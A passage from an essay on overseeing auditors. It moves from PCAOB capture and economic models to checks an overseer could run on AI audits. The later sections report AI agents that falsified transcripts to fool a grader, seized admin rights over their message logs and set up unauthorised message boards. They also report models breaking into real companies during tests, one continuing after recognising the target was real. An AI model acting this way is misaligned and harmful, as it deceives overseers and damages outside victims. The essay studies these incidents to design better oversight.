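Holder and Wada both leaked information while looking for jobs at KPMG, according to the SEC. In the collusion model, a job was the side payment, and KPMG did hire Holder. Wada also resented the PCAOB for passing him over, so the hope of a job may not have been his only motive.

Kramer raises another concern, about people who move from audit firms to the overseer. Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, the firm whose deficiency rate fell the most. PCAOB ethics rules may have required the first two to recuse themselves from any decision on a challenge by EY, but nobody has said publicly whether they did. These ties are weak evidence of favouritism, because Deloitte reached the same 5% rate and Kramer mentions no such ties to Deloitte.

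An overseer also needs people who understand the work. The PCAOB says it has more than 500 inspectors and that the leaders and members of its inspection teams have decades of relevant experience. A ban on hiring from audit firms would protect the overseer's loyalty but make it less competent, because someone who has never audited a bank would struggle to judge whether an auditor had tested a bank's loan reserves properly.

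Audit firms could also improve their audits by hiring former inspectors, who can teach them what good evidence looks like. KPMG's experience is discouraging, though. Sweet and Holder both knew bank audits well, but the PCAOB still found deficient work at six of the ten replacement banks. KPMG used their contacts and stolen documents instead of relying on their knowledge.

An inspector who hopes for a job in the industry may become more lenient to please a future employer, or stricter to impress one by finding problems that others miss. The leaks at the PCAOB involved three of its several hundred employees, so they cannot show which effect is more common. A better test would compare the findings of inspectors who later joined an audit firm with those of colleagues who inspected the same firm and stayed at the regulator. If the inspectors who left reported fewer problems in the months before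 leaving, that would suggest capture.

Pay also affects the risk of capture. The PCAOB's 2026 budget cut the salaries of its best-paid staff, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. The cuts save money but make a job offer from an audit firm more tempting.

Audit firms have less influence over the PCAOB's funding because they do not pay its compulsory fee. But the fee does not protect the PCAOB from the SEC, which approves its total budget. The SEC's chief accountant called the smaller 2026 budget "progress", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026).

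An overseer of AI auditors would probably depend more on the industry, because it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as developers and auditors do, and many of its staff would expect to return to the industry. It could let only a few people see its list of planned re-audits, record who opens it, and bar staff from cases involving a past or likely future employer. In a field with only a handful of developers, barring staff in this way could leave too few people for some cases.

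### Official approval for lenient audits

A captured overseer can be worse than none, because people trust its approval. Suppose that one developer in five has a serious safety problem, and that a strict auditor reports 80% of such problems while a lenient one reports 20%. After a clean report, the chance of a hidden problem is about 5% if the auditor is strict and about 17% if it is lenient. A cautious customer who cannot tell the auditors apart would assume 17%. If a captured overseer certifies the lenient auditor as strict, the customer will assume 5%, and the actual risk will be more than three times what they expect.

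The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they described inspection reports as an important consideration when they evaluate auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. They found trends in deficiency rates and comparisons between firms especially useful. If the 8% rate reflects softer inspections, these committees are relying on a comparison that makes the largest firms look better than they are. EY already says its results "validate" its investments.

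False approval can also mislead the overseer. In 2016 the PCAOB labelled two of the bank audits whose files Sweet had reviewed "positive quality events", meaning it wanted to learn what had made them so good.

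## When honest oversight still lowers audit standards

Even an overseer that takes no bribes and resists political pressure can lower audit standards. Auditors may work less because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, or follow a checklist because that is what the overseer enforces. Badly designed payments can drive careful auditors out of the market, and an official licence can make a weak audit as useful to a developer as a thorough one. Most of the support for these effects comes from economic models. There is less evidence that they occur among auditors than that inspection improves audits.

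### When auditors rely on the second check

A re-audit makes an auditor more careful if the auditor is penalized for missed faults that the overseer finds. But an auditor also has a reason to be careful without an overseer, because a fault it misses may harm the public and lead to lost clients or a lawsuit. If the overseer catches the fault first, the auditor avoids those consequences, so the re-audit can give it less reason to look for faults.

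Suppose a public failure costs the auditor 160, and catching a share *e* of serious faults costs it 100*e*². Without an overseer, the auditor does best to catch 80% of them. An overseer then starts to catch 30% of the faults the auditor misses, before they do any harm.

| Second check | Auditor's penalty when the overseer corrects it | Faults the auditor catches | Faults that either catches |
|---|---|---|---|
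| None | – | 80% | 80% |
| Catches 30% of missed faults | 0 | 56% | 69% |
| Catches 30% of missed faults | 80 | 68% | 78% |
| Catches 30% of missed faults | 160 | 80% | 86% |

If the auditor faces no penalty when the overseer corrects it, the two together catch fewer faults than the auditor used to catch alone. In this example, adding a weak second check without a penalty has this effect only if the auditor would otherwise catch more than half of the faults. The auditor keeps up its effort if a correction by the overseer harms it as much as a public failure would.

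The timing of the check also matters. PCAOB inspectors read the files after the auditor has signed its opinion, so they can't catch a mistake beforehand as a review of the draft could. This may help explain why the studies of PCAOB inspections found signs that auditors did more work, such as higher fees. If an AI overseer reviewed every draft report before publication, the auditor would be more likely to rely on it to catch mistakes.

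Studies of other monitors provide more direct evidence of substitution. In the Indonesian road projects Olken studied, inviting more villagers to meetings had little effect on average, but Gonzalez and colleagues found that participation had a large effect in villages without an official audit and none in audited ones. Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied the holding companies to which 86% of US banks belong. The Federal Reserve, their main supervisor, collects full quarterly accounts from large holding companies but only the parent company's annual accounts from small ones. Bisetti concluded that the Fed's monitoring reduces shareholders' monitoring costs.

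Shareholders benefit from that saving if the Fed looks for the problems they would have looked for themselves. The same condition applies to an AI developer's customers. If a hospital stops testing a model on its own patients' records because an auditor has certified the model, the hospital loses a check that the auditor may never have made.

### Strict standards and lost expertise

Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Auditing standards, professional judgment, and audit quality*, modelled why requiring auditors to do more testing can backfire. In their model, some auditors would have to compensate investors for an audit failure, so they want to do the right amount of work. Others expect to escape liability and would do nothing. A minimum standard forces the second group to test, but it also makes the first group run tests they judge unnecessary.

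The wasted tests cost money immediately. Over time, auditors also invest less in learning to tell risky cases from safe ones, because that skill is worth less when the standard requires the same tests for both.

Invented numbers show how this works in the model, which Gao and Zhang (2017) set out in full in a working paper. Suppose half of all audits are low-risk and half are high-risk. Without any testing, auditors would pass a bad company 20% of the time in a low-risk case and 80% of the time in a high-risk one, and testing reduces these rates in proportion to how much is done. Experts can tell the cases apart, so they do 20% of the possible tests in a low-risk case and 80% in a high-risk one. Other auditors cannot, so they do 50% in both. Of all auditors, 95% would have to pay for a failure and 80% are experts. The overseer then requires everyone to do at least 50% of the tests.

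| | No standard | Soon after the standard | After auditors adjust their training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors who can tell the cases apart | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Bad companies that pass | 19% | 16% | 20% |

At first fewer bad companies pass, because auditors test more. But experts can no longer save effort on the easy cases, which halves the benefit of expertise. If the cost of training rises the way Gao and Zhang assume in their main example, the share of experts also halves. More auditors then do only 50% of the tests in high-risk cases, where an expert would have done 80%, and more bad companies pass than before the standard took effect.

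In the model, audit fees rise whether or not audit quality improves. Gao and Zhang warn that studies done soon after a new standard takes effect will make it look better than it is, because expertise takes years to decline. For the same reason, an overseer that cares mainly about the near future will be tempted to set its standards too high.

If every audit carries the same risk, auditors' judgement has no value and a moderate minimum standard improves quality. Gao and Zhang find that the best standard is stricter when auditors are more likely to escape liability and looser when cases vary more. In frontier AI, auditors who depend on developers have reasons to do too little, which favours a stricter standard, but the dangers differ greatly between models, which favours a looser one. A fixed minimum is therefore safer for routine steps, such as confirming that the tested model is the one the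 developer released, than for searching for new dangers.

The PCAOB's first major auditing standard, issued in 2004, required auditors to test companies' internal controls in unprecedented detail, and many auditors considered much of the work unnecessary. In 2007 the PCAOB removed many of the requirements and acknowledged that they "could contribute to a checklist approach to compliance". This is good evidence that rules had displaced judgement, but it does not show that auditors caught fewer errors as a result.

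A standard can also be so strict that auditors stop trying to meet it. Gao and Zhang describe a 1993 model by Dye in which compliance fully protects an auditor from lawsuits. If the overseer sets the standard too high, the auditor finds compliance too expensive, does less work than before and accepts the risk of a lawsuit.

Telling courts and inspectors to respect reasonable judgements may not help either. In *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors’ Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?*, Kang, Piercey and Trotman (2019) tested such a rule in an experiment. Their results suggest it may make auditors rely even more on traditional procedures, although the auditors believed the newer ones worked better. Assurance from the firm's national office that the procedures were reasonable did not seem to solve the problem. AI auditing has few traditional procedures so far, but the first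 written standards will create some.

### Independence and the guidance auditors give

To fix its model, a developer needs to know what the auditor considers unsafe, but if it knows the exact threshold, it can adjust the model to barely pass. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, studies this problem in financial auditing and finds that making auditors more independent can reduce the guidance they give.

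In the model, a manager wants to report the highest possible value for an asset, while the auditor wants the report to be close to the correct value, which only the auditor knows. The auditor can only accept or reject the manager's figure and loses something by rejecting it, so it accepts small errors. Matsuno measures independence by the size of this loss. A more independent auditor loses less and therefore tolerates only smaller errors.

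Suppose the correct value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 9, and the auditor accepts errors of up to 1. If the auditor says nothing, the manager does best to report 8, which the auditor rejects three times out of four. If the auditor reveals that the value is 5, the manager reports 6, the highest figure the auditor will accept. The auditor does best to divide the values into five equal ranges and tell the manager which one contains the correct value. The manager then always submits an acceptable figure, and the auditor's average loss is about 70% lower than if it had said nothing.

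Greater independence usually leads the auditor to use narrower ranges, because the manager needs more precise guidance to satisfy a stricter auditor. The exception arises when low values are possible and the manager has little to lose by gambling on a high report. If the value can lie anywhere from 0 to 9, the auditor's best ranges are these:

| Largest error the auditor accepts | Low range | Middle range | High range | Share of the manager's uncertainty removed |
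|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5.75 | 5.75 to 9 | 88.4% |
| 2.3 (more independent) | 0 to 2.3 | 2.3 to 5.65 | 5.65 to 9 | 88.0% |

The more independent auditor has to be more precise about low values to stop the manager from gambling, which leaves wider ranges for higher values. Overall the manager learns slightly less, but a loss of 0.4 percentage points is too small to justify preferring a dependent auditor. For evenly spread values, Matsuno also proves that the loss cannot occur if the lowest possible value is greater than the largest error the auditor accepts.

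Auditor independence also has a benefit in the same model. A manager who can choose the business deal as well as what to report may prefer a worse deal that is easier to overstate, and a more independent auditor leaves less room for this. In one of Matsuno's examples, the manager chooses a deal worth 42 on average over one worth 48 because he can report the first at 51.5 and the second at only 50. An AI developer could have a similar reason to prefer a design whose safety is easy to exaggerate.

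Matsuno cites one episode that fits the concern about guidance. In the early years of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, critics complained that auditors had stopped advising companies on complex accounting questions, and the regulator responded by stressing that auditors were allowed to give such advice. But auditors may have stopped because they feared breaking the new rules, which they could have done without the strategic calculation in the model.

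In the model, high pass rates can also have an innocent explanation. More than 99% of US public companies receive a clean opinion on their accounts. Lenient auditors could produce this figure, but so could auditors who tell their clients enough for them to submit acceptable accounts. An overseer of AI auditors should therefore not treat a high pass rate as proof of collusion, especially if developers fix problems before the final report.

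### An auditing market that the state cannot see into

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can prevent a market for good AI audits from forming, even though such bounties seem a natural way to encourage thorough work. Their model, which Bova and colleagues (2024) published in revised form, has a government, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, each of which must use an auditor. The government decides how to pay the auditors but cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

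Each auditor first chooses its quality. In the main example, a high-quality auditor invests in tools and skilled staff, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and makes a loss of 1 before any government payment. A low-quality auditor doesn't make this investment, catches no unsafe companies and breaks even. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have.

The companies then compete in pairs to bring a new AI system to market. Skipping safety work costs nothing and makes a company 1.5 times as fast, but it carries a 60% risk of a disaster in which the company loses the prize. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. These are a company's average earnings from the race:

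| | With low-quality auditors | With high-quality auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies are safe | 49 | 49 |
| The company is safe but its rival is not | −1 | 39 |
| Both companies are unsafe | 30 | 25 |

With low-quality auditors, both companies would be better off if both worked safely. But a company that works safely loses the race if its rival doesn't, so both cut corners. With high-quality auditors, a company earns more by working safely whatever its rival does. Good auditing therefore makes companies work safely mainly by deterring them from cutting corners, and auditors seldom catch anyone.

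### Bounties and vigilant incentives

A flat government payment would not improve the auditors, since good and bad ones would both receive it. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. Under the first, which the published paper calls "adversarial incentives", the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Under the second, which both papers call "vigilant incentives", the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

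With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn the following:

| How companies behave | Bounty: high-quality auditor | Bounty: low-quality auditor | Vigilant: high-quality auditor | Vigilant: low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the cost of good auditing, even if every company stays unsafe. With a bounty of 5, a high-quality auditor would earn 2 on average if the companies stayed unsafe. But companies start to work safely when they see a high-quality auditor, which leaves the auditor with nothing to catch and a loss of 1. An auditor that foresees this will not invest in quality, however large the bounty. The companies then remain unsafe and the government pays almost nothing, which could look like a sign that the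 companies are safe.

If low-quality auditors can occasionally catch an unsafe company, the bounty makes matters worse. Companies are unsafe only when they have a low-quality auditor, so only low-quality auditors ever collect the bounty.

Vigilant incentives reverse this result. A high-quality auditor keeps the payment because its clients work safely, while a low-quality auditor loses it because its clients do not. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing, which is 1 in the example. This minimum can be slightly higher if low-quality auditors sometimes catch an unsafe company and so keep the money.

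Real auditors and companies may not reason this far ahead, so Bova and colleagues also use evolutionary game theory, in which members of each group tend to copy peers who earn more and very occasionally try something new. Bounties still fail because any auditor that invests in quality soon finds no unsafe companies to catch and stops investing. The companies then return to unsafe work and almost never leave it.

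Vigilant incentives do much better, but they do not always work. If companies habitually work safely whatever their auditor does, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2. Auditors become complacent, and some companies then go back to cutting corners. High-quality auditors also struggle to establish themselves where every company is unsafe, because even they miss many offenders and lose the payment. Based on the figures in the table, a payment above about 2.8 would overcome this.

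Bova and colleagues find that a larger payment also encourages strict auditing where the risk is low, which slows down useful products. In their example, society gains from making companies safer when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, society benefits more from getting the product sooner, and above it, companies tend to work safely anyway. These limits count only the companies' own gains and losses, so counting harm to the public would justify caution at lower risks.

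Bounties fail in this model because companies can judge an auditor's quality before they decide how to behave, and because they know whether they are safe. AI developers often don't know whether their models are safe, since someone may discover a dangerous ability long after release, even if the developer worked carefully. Auditors would then still have something to find, and a bounty could reward good work. Secret tests would also help, because a developer could not spot a weak auditor and relax in response. An overseer could also plant faults itself so that auditors still have bounties to earn, as in Rahman's example of the restaurant till. Without such measures, the argument against relying mainly on bounties is strong.

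Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out what auditors missed, so Bova and colleagues want it to monitor AI incidents itself. Their model assumes it always finds out. If it discovered only one missed case in five, a low-quality auditor would usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to exceed 5 instead of 1 to make good auditing worthwhile. For a rare catastrophe, the discovery would also come too late. Making auditors forfeit a deposit after a failed re-audit would have a similar effect without waiting for an accident.

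Cutting the number of companies to about 10 weakened the benefit of the incentives, which is a concern because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to about 10 made no difference. Combining bounties with vigilant incentives also weakened their effect, so offering both is not necessarily safer for a government.

### A licence that protects weak work

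Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. Scholl (2026), in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that licensed AI auditors would repeat the agencies' failure. The government had certified the agencies, but a bank that expected a poor grade from one could go to a more lenient one. An agency that held to a poor grade lost business immediately, while any penalty for inaccurate ratings was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten the agency's survival. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a penalty of 100 in ten years is equivalent to only about 39 today.

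Scholl is responding to a proposal by Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Under the proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from one of these auditors and would gain partial protection from some kinds of liability. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the developer Anthropic have made a similar proposal.

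Protection from liability can make a developer prefer a weaker audit even if the licensing body is honest. Suppose lawsuits would cost a developer 100 on average, and a thorough audit costs 30, including delays, and prevents half of the harm. Without a licensing scheme, the developer would choose the thorough audit because it lowers their total cost from 100 to 80. Now suppose a certificate from any licensed auditor removes 60% of the developer's liability, and one licensed auditor offers a superficial audit that costs 5 and prevents no harm. The developer would switch to the superficial audit because their total cost would be 45, compared with 50 for the thorough one.

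In this example, the developer would stay with the thorough audit if the certificate removed less than half of its liability. It might also stay if it lost the protection whenever its auditor had skipped required work. The problem arises when a certificate gives the same protection no matter how careful the audit was.

Supporters of licensed auditors can reply that, under the proposals, a government could withdraw the licence of an auditor whose clients fail to achieve the required safety outcomes. Competition would also give auditors a reason to develop better tests. Freedman argues, in Scholl's account, that independent verification could separate technical facts from political choices about how to act on them. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer. They had considered the rating agencies too, since Bova and colleagues take that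 comparison from Clark and Hadfield's 2019 proposal. Clark and Hadfield also advised that private regulators should not entirely replace government monitoring.

This reply depends on whether the government would withdraw a licence. Scholl notes that governments have chosen not to destroy large accounting firms because too few would remain. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Frontier AI has even fewer qualified auditors, so a threat to withdraw a licence would be less credible there. A government could more credibly threaten smaller penalties, such as barring an auditor from new clients for a year.

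Clients can punish a bad auditor too, as Arthur Andersen's did by leaving after Enron, but this only encourages strict audits if clients want them. Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer auditors that make few demands, because neither the buyers nor the developers would bear all the harm from an accident.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to improve the tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests addressing this by paying randomly assigned auditors more for accuracy, but accuracy is much harder to measure in an AI audit.

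The history of the rating agencies is evidence that a licence fails to protect the public when the customer can still choose the result. It does not show how much harm the licence itself did, because banks also chose and paid the agencies, and that arrangement could have inflated ratings without any government approval.

### Overseers of unequal strictness

Companies and auditors may answer to more than one overseer, and the overseers may apply the same rules differently. State-chartered US banks have a state supervisor and a federal one, which take turns examining them on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank. Because neither the bank nor the supervisors chose the timing, differences between banks cannot easily explain the results.

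Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did, according to the 2012 working paper. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, larger capital cushions and lower profits. This suggests the stricter supervisors made banks admit losses they would otherwise have reported later.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, and that banks there repaid less of their government assistance. These are associations, and a weak local economy could contribute to both leniency and bank failures. Still, they make it hard to explain the gap between state and federal supervisors as excessive federal strictness.

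State and federal supervisors differed in leniency partly because they gave different weight to local economic conditions and partly because they had different resources. The 2012 version attributed part of the variation between states to capture by the industry, but the published version found no support for self-interest, including the hope of a job in banking. An honest supervisor can evidently be lenient because it worries that strictness would hurt the local economy. An overseer in a region that relies on an AI developer for jobs and taxes could act the same way.

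State supervisors had a chance to dispute the findings, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on the working paper. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time, which connected them to one side of the comparison. The fixed rotation protects somewhat against bias, because the researchers could not choose which supervisor examined which bank.

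Predictable rotation can also weaken deterrence. In the earlier re-audit example, collusion failed if hidden findings had about a 27% chance of being exposed. Suppose a strict overseer exposes 40% of them and a lenient one 20%. If auditors do not know which overseer will examine their work, the average chance is 30% and they have reason to be honest. If the two overseers take turns on a published schedule, auditors can collude in the lenient overseer's years, and if auditors can choose their overseer, they can collude every year.

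The US banking rotation at least prevents banks from always having the more lenient supervisor. AI overseers in different states or countries could achieve more by drawing lots to decide who does each re-audit, after the auditor has finished its report. They could also sometimes review the same audit independently and compare conclusions, which would reveal differences in strictness before auditors learned to exploit them.

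## What an overseer can re-check in an AI audit

Oversight deters auditors from softening their findings only if they have a real chance of being caught. PCAOB inspectors look for softened findings mainly in the auditor's files. An overseer of AI auditors could also repeat a test, if somebody has kept a copy of the model.

| Method | Access the overseer needs | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
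| Read the auditor's working papers and drafts | The auditor's files, including the developer's confidential material | Low for a short report, high for thousands of transcripts | Tests the auditor never ran, and anything agreed aloud |
| Re-run tests | The same model version with its filters, prompts and tools | Computing time and skilled staff | Dangers that the original tests did not cover |
| Commission a second team | The same access as the first auditor | About as much as the first audit | Whatever the developer withheld from both teams |
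| Plant known faults | Records or a model that the overseer can alter | Low for records, high for a model | Real faults unlike the planted ones |
| Compare reports with later incidents | Complete and prompt incident reports | Low | Faults that have not yet caused visible harm |
| Hear staff complaints | A confidential channel to the auditor's and developer's staff | Low | Problems that no employee has noticed |

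### Working papers and drafts

An AI auditor's files should contain the prompts it used, the model's complete answers, the grades it gave them and each draft of the report. An overseer can compare the drafts to see whether a finding became milder, and messages between the auditor and the developer may show why. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it let readers make this comparison by publishing both the original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences.

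The overseer also needs access to material that the public cannot see. For another review, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model. An overseer without that copy could not tell whether METR had judged the report fairly. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 verbatim excerpts, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. An overseer with both versions could check whether the paraphrases weakened the evidence.

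The AI system under investigation may also have altered the records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed an automated grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked steps, though the ones researchers found were all small and easy to spot. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over a system that stored their messages. OpenAI copied the messages for investigators on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought agents were unlikely to have changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. An overseer should therefore ask for logs stored where the model could not access them.

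### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI carrying out the Hugging Face review. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not read it all themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

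Wijk and colleagues found these agents much less reliable than human researchers. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, summarising an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project, did not make clear that it was malicious. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The agents produced well over a thousand pages, too many for the researchers to verify, but the researchers could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI help.

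GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. An overseer could have a different model re-read a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI would object to sharing its secrets with a rival developer's model, but it could run an openly available model on its own computers.

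An overseer could repeat some of the researchers' checks with little effort. For example, the researchers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board.

Time and scope were greater limits. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes would help or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. Even the narrower review used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

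### Re-running the tests

The researchers could not question the model most involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access, so its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it prevents anyone from repeating a test. A law could require developers to keep a sealed copy of every audited model that could be restored under supervision at the overseer's request.

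Developers keep changing models that remain in service, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would also help an overseer avoid mistaking an outdated report for a lenient one.

Two honest teams can get different results even from identical copies of a model, because it may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of attempts. An auditor who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing none, while an overseer who tries 500 times has a chance of less than 1%. If only the overseer saw them, that would show that the auditor had tested too little, but not that it had hidden anything. A dangerous answer that appeared in the auditor's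 files but not in its report would be much stronger evidence of leniency.

Results also depend on who writes the prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who knows the test cases can change how the model responds to them without removing the underlying flaw. The overseer should therefore run both the original prompts and some new ones. If the model passes only the original ones, either the developer has prepared it for the test or the auditor's questions were too narrow.

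An overseer with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, which is enough to repeat a simple test. With white-box access, it can also examine the model's inner workings and retrain a copy to check for dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues also recommend outside-the-box access to documents, training data and the developer's test results. They describe ways to protect secrets, such as secure rooms on the developer's premises and software that lets auditors experiment on a model without copying it.

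Re-running a test does not help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, since the overseer would see the same good behaviour as the auditor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model can often distinguish tests from real use, even when its reasoning does not mention the difference. He agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expected later versions to get better at telling the two apart. The overseer could compare test results with records of how the model acts in ordinary use, if the developer is willing and legally able to share them.

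### Second teams and planted faults

A second team could re-examine only the conclusions on which a release depends, using its own prompts and without seeing the first report. But it must answer the same questions as the first team. The public has two reports on the Hugging Face attack, one from OpenAI and one from outside researchers, but neither team had the job of checking the other's report. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

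A second team would be hard to staff with people who have no connection to the first. METR has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of the people qualified to check its work have ties to it or to the same developers. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests but also helps fund METR. An overseer could recruit cybersecurity specialists and university researchers for parts of the job, and disclose any ties that remain.

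Planted faults need fewer experts, because the overseer already knows the right answer. The theory is about whether such tests make an auditor put in effort, but they can also measure how well its tools work. Before an auditor's AI agents analyse a set of transcripts, the overseer could insert 20 that show a model doing something malicious. If the agents report 14 of them, the estimated miss rate is 30%, although with so few examples the true rate could be from about 15% to 50%. This test would have been useful in the Hugging Face review, where the researchers knew their agents made errors but not how many.

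Planting a fault in a model is harder, because someone has to retrain a copy so that it misbehaves in certain situations, keep that copy away from customers and stop the developer from warning the auditor.

### The fault in Irregular's tests

Major AI developers trust the startup Irregular to test their models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In Irregular's cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Some of the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations.

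According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the next day, 24 July, it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular on 27 July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

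Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they mostly assumed that real computers were part of the exercise. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four separate runs and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A model can therefore mistake the real world for a test, which complicates the concern about models that recognise tests.

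An overseer would probably not have found the break-ins by reading a sample of the files. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The open connection would have been much easier to detect. Anthropic said that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and monitored the tests as they ran. An inspector could have tried to load an outside web page from each test machine. Repeating the tests without first checking for open connections might have led to more break-ins.

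Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR's outside review of the incidents, according to SecurityWeek. They showed a fourth break-in, from January, in another test built by Irregular.

The other developers learned of the fault in different ways, and it became public slowly. Meta said it found out when Irregular notified it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password. Google decided this did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the break-ins in September after a newspaper reported them. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of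 the same issue and that it had informed the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the episode was largely about one supplier, Irregular, rather than four developers losing control of their models. An overseer that relied on public incidents would have taken weeks to see the connection. If auditors had been required to report such faults to the overseer in confidence, it could have done so at once and warned Irregular's other clients.

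Irregular investigated itself. In August its spokesperson declined to say whether other clients had been affected, but said the company was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. An outside expert later told The Record that Irregular was conflating one cause with one incident. A senator's letter about the test went to Meta (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts and access to the models, which should help establish what Claude did. But Anthropic did not mention access to Irregular's records, and none of the companies has named an outside body that examined Irregular's controls.

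Staff complaints could not have exposed the open connection, because no one at either company knew about it. They work better when employees have seen something that the files leave out. The KPMG leaks, for instance, ended after a partner reported her suspicions. During the Hugging Face review, several researchers interviewed at OpenAI said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The transcripts in the investigation mostly began in July, so they would not have shown this.

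### Checks that developers can predict

A single audit soon goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want to combine periodic audits with continuous monitoring. But a developer that reports on itself repeatedly gets repeated chances to mislead. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this over 12 rounds of reports. Its data are invented, so the results show which checks can defeat which tricks, but not how often companies use the tricks.

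An audited party can report honestly when an audit is due and exaggerate the rest of the time. In the simulation, when the schedule was known, the audited rounds showed none of this exaggeration. When the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept them secret, some of the exaggeration appeared in audited rounds.

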